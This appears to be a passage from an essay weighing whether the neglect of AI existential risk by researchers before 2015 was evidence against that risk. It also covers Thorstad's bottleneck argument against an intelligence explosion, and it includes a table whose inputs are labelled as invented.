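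Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research, even if it does a large share of the work. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of an algorithm's component processes cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to research if people have to do a tenth of it at their old speed, however quickly AI does the rest.

A few years of faster progress would not refute Thorstad, because he accepts that growth can accelerate for a while before it slows. The faster progress may also have come from companies spending more on staff and computers. A series of doublings, each quicker than the last without any increase in human effort or computing power, would be much stronger evidence against him.

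Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, people who believe AI poses an existential risk have more to prove, though he does not claim to have refuted AI risk in general. They must show that machines developing more slowly could still come to dominate everyone else, that less powerful machines could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future, and that there is reason to act now rather than leave the problem to later generations. A critic could therefore accept that the risk is real and still doubt that it is near or that anyone can usefully work on it yet.

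### Neglect and AI risk before 2015

In 2014 there was a good case for counting the neglect as evidence against the danger. Good's argument had been in print for almost fifty years, and anyone could check it without special data or equipment. Leading AI researchers had discussed the danger at Lake Como and on the AAAI panel. Many academics had permanent posts, and anyone who convincingly demonstrated a threat to humanity would probably have become famous. Scientists in other fields had investigated dangers in their own work, as when physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If AI researchers had found something comparable, at least one of them would probably have said so. On this view, c was at least 0.5, and neglect should have lowered a 10 per cent estimate to 6.9 per cent or less.

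The best reply comes from the polls of 1972 and of 2012 and 2013. Their samples were unrepresentative, but they suggest that many researchers considered the risk more than negligible, and hardly any published on it. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from experts' silence that they think a risk negligible. In the model, serious risks would then remain neglected after examination almost as often as imaginary ones. If those rates were 70 and 80 per cent, with c still at 0.5, neglect would lower a 10 per cent estimate only to 9.5 per cent.

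Few of the people who examined whether an intelligence explosion is likely had everything they needed to find the answer. It depends on computer science, the economics of research and what a machine with given goals would do. The Lake Como group met only once, and the AAAI panel did not explain its scepticism in its interim report. These efforts might have caught an obvious danger, but they could easily have missed one that depended on machines nobody had built.

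Both cases are stronger for some claims about AI risk than for others. The table shows three of these claims separately. Its inputs are invented, and each claim starts at a probability of 50 per cent to make the effects easy to compare.

| Claim | c | Neglect after examination, if true | Neglect after examination, if false | Probability after neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is real | 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 49% |
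| The risk is near | 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Useful work is possible now | 0.4 | 30% | 70% | 45% |

Neglect was probably most informative about whether the risk was near. AI researchers saw every day what their programs could not do, and they had strong incentives to announce progress toward human-level machines. If such machines had been a few years away, many researchers would have noticed, and at least some would probably have talked about the consequences. Their judgement was imperfect, since the success of neural networks surprised many specialists.

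Researchers' reluctance was better evidence about whether they could have produced work that reviewers would accept than about whether that work would have reduced the risk. Thorstad's warning about acting too early applies here, because safety methods designed for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to today's deep learning. The warning applies less to conceptual work, such as stating Good's argument precisely and looking for its flaws.

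Neglect was weakest as evidence about whether the risk from AI was real, because no discipline was responsible for that question and the answer depended on future machines that researchers could not study. Someone in 2014 who concluded from the neglect that AI would never be dangerous was therefore relying mainly on evidence that it would not be dangerous soon.

The silence of other disciplines added little evidence about Good's argument. Economists and biologists may never have come across it, and many would have assumed that AI researchers had dealt with it. Wallach similarly warns that in archaeology, an empty site is good evidence about that site but not about a whole region. The absence of earlier remains at many American sites supported the view that people reached the Americas about 13,500 years ago, until finds elsewhere strongly challenged it.

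### What hindsight can show

Later events alone cannot show whether someone reasoned well in 2014. Suppose an observer lowered her estimate of the probability that the risk was serious from 10 to 6.9 per cent because of the neglect, and the risk later proves serious. Her reasoning may still have been sound, because if her estimates are accurate, about seven in every hundred claims to which she gives that probability should turn out to be true. If AI never causes a catastrophe, that would not prove her right either, because a serious risk may not lead to a catastrophe, or people may prevent it.

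Later research can improve our estimates of the inputs. Powell's archival work on the Lake Como meeting, published in 2023, makes it more likely that competent people had looked, but less likely that Michie would have reported everything that worried him. Someone writing in 2010 could not have used these findings, so we shouldn't blame them for choosing a different value of c.

The growth of AI safety research after 2015 shows that researchers would work on the question once they had money and more capable systems to study. Earlier researchers had neither, so the growth does not show that they were wrong to wait.

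Hindsight is most useful for judging claims about timing. The Lake Como group said in 1972 that it was too early to act, and human-level machines did not arrive in the following four decades. The AAAI panel is harder to judge. Selman and many of his colleagues became more concerned within about five years of its meeting, which could mean that the panel had been overconfident or that its members responded sensibly to new evidence. To tell which, we would need to know how likely the members had thought such rapid progress was, but their interim report gave no probabilities.
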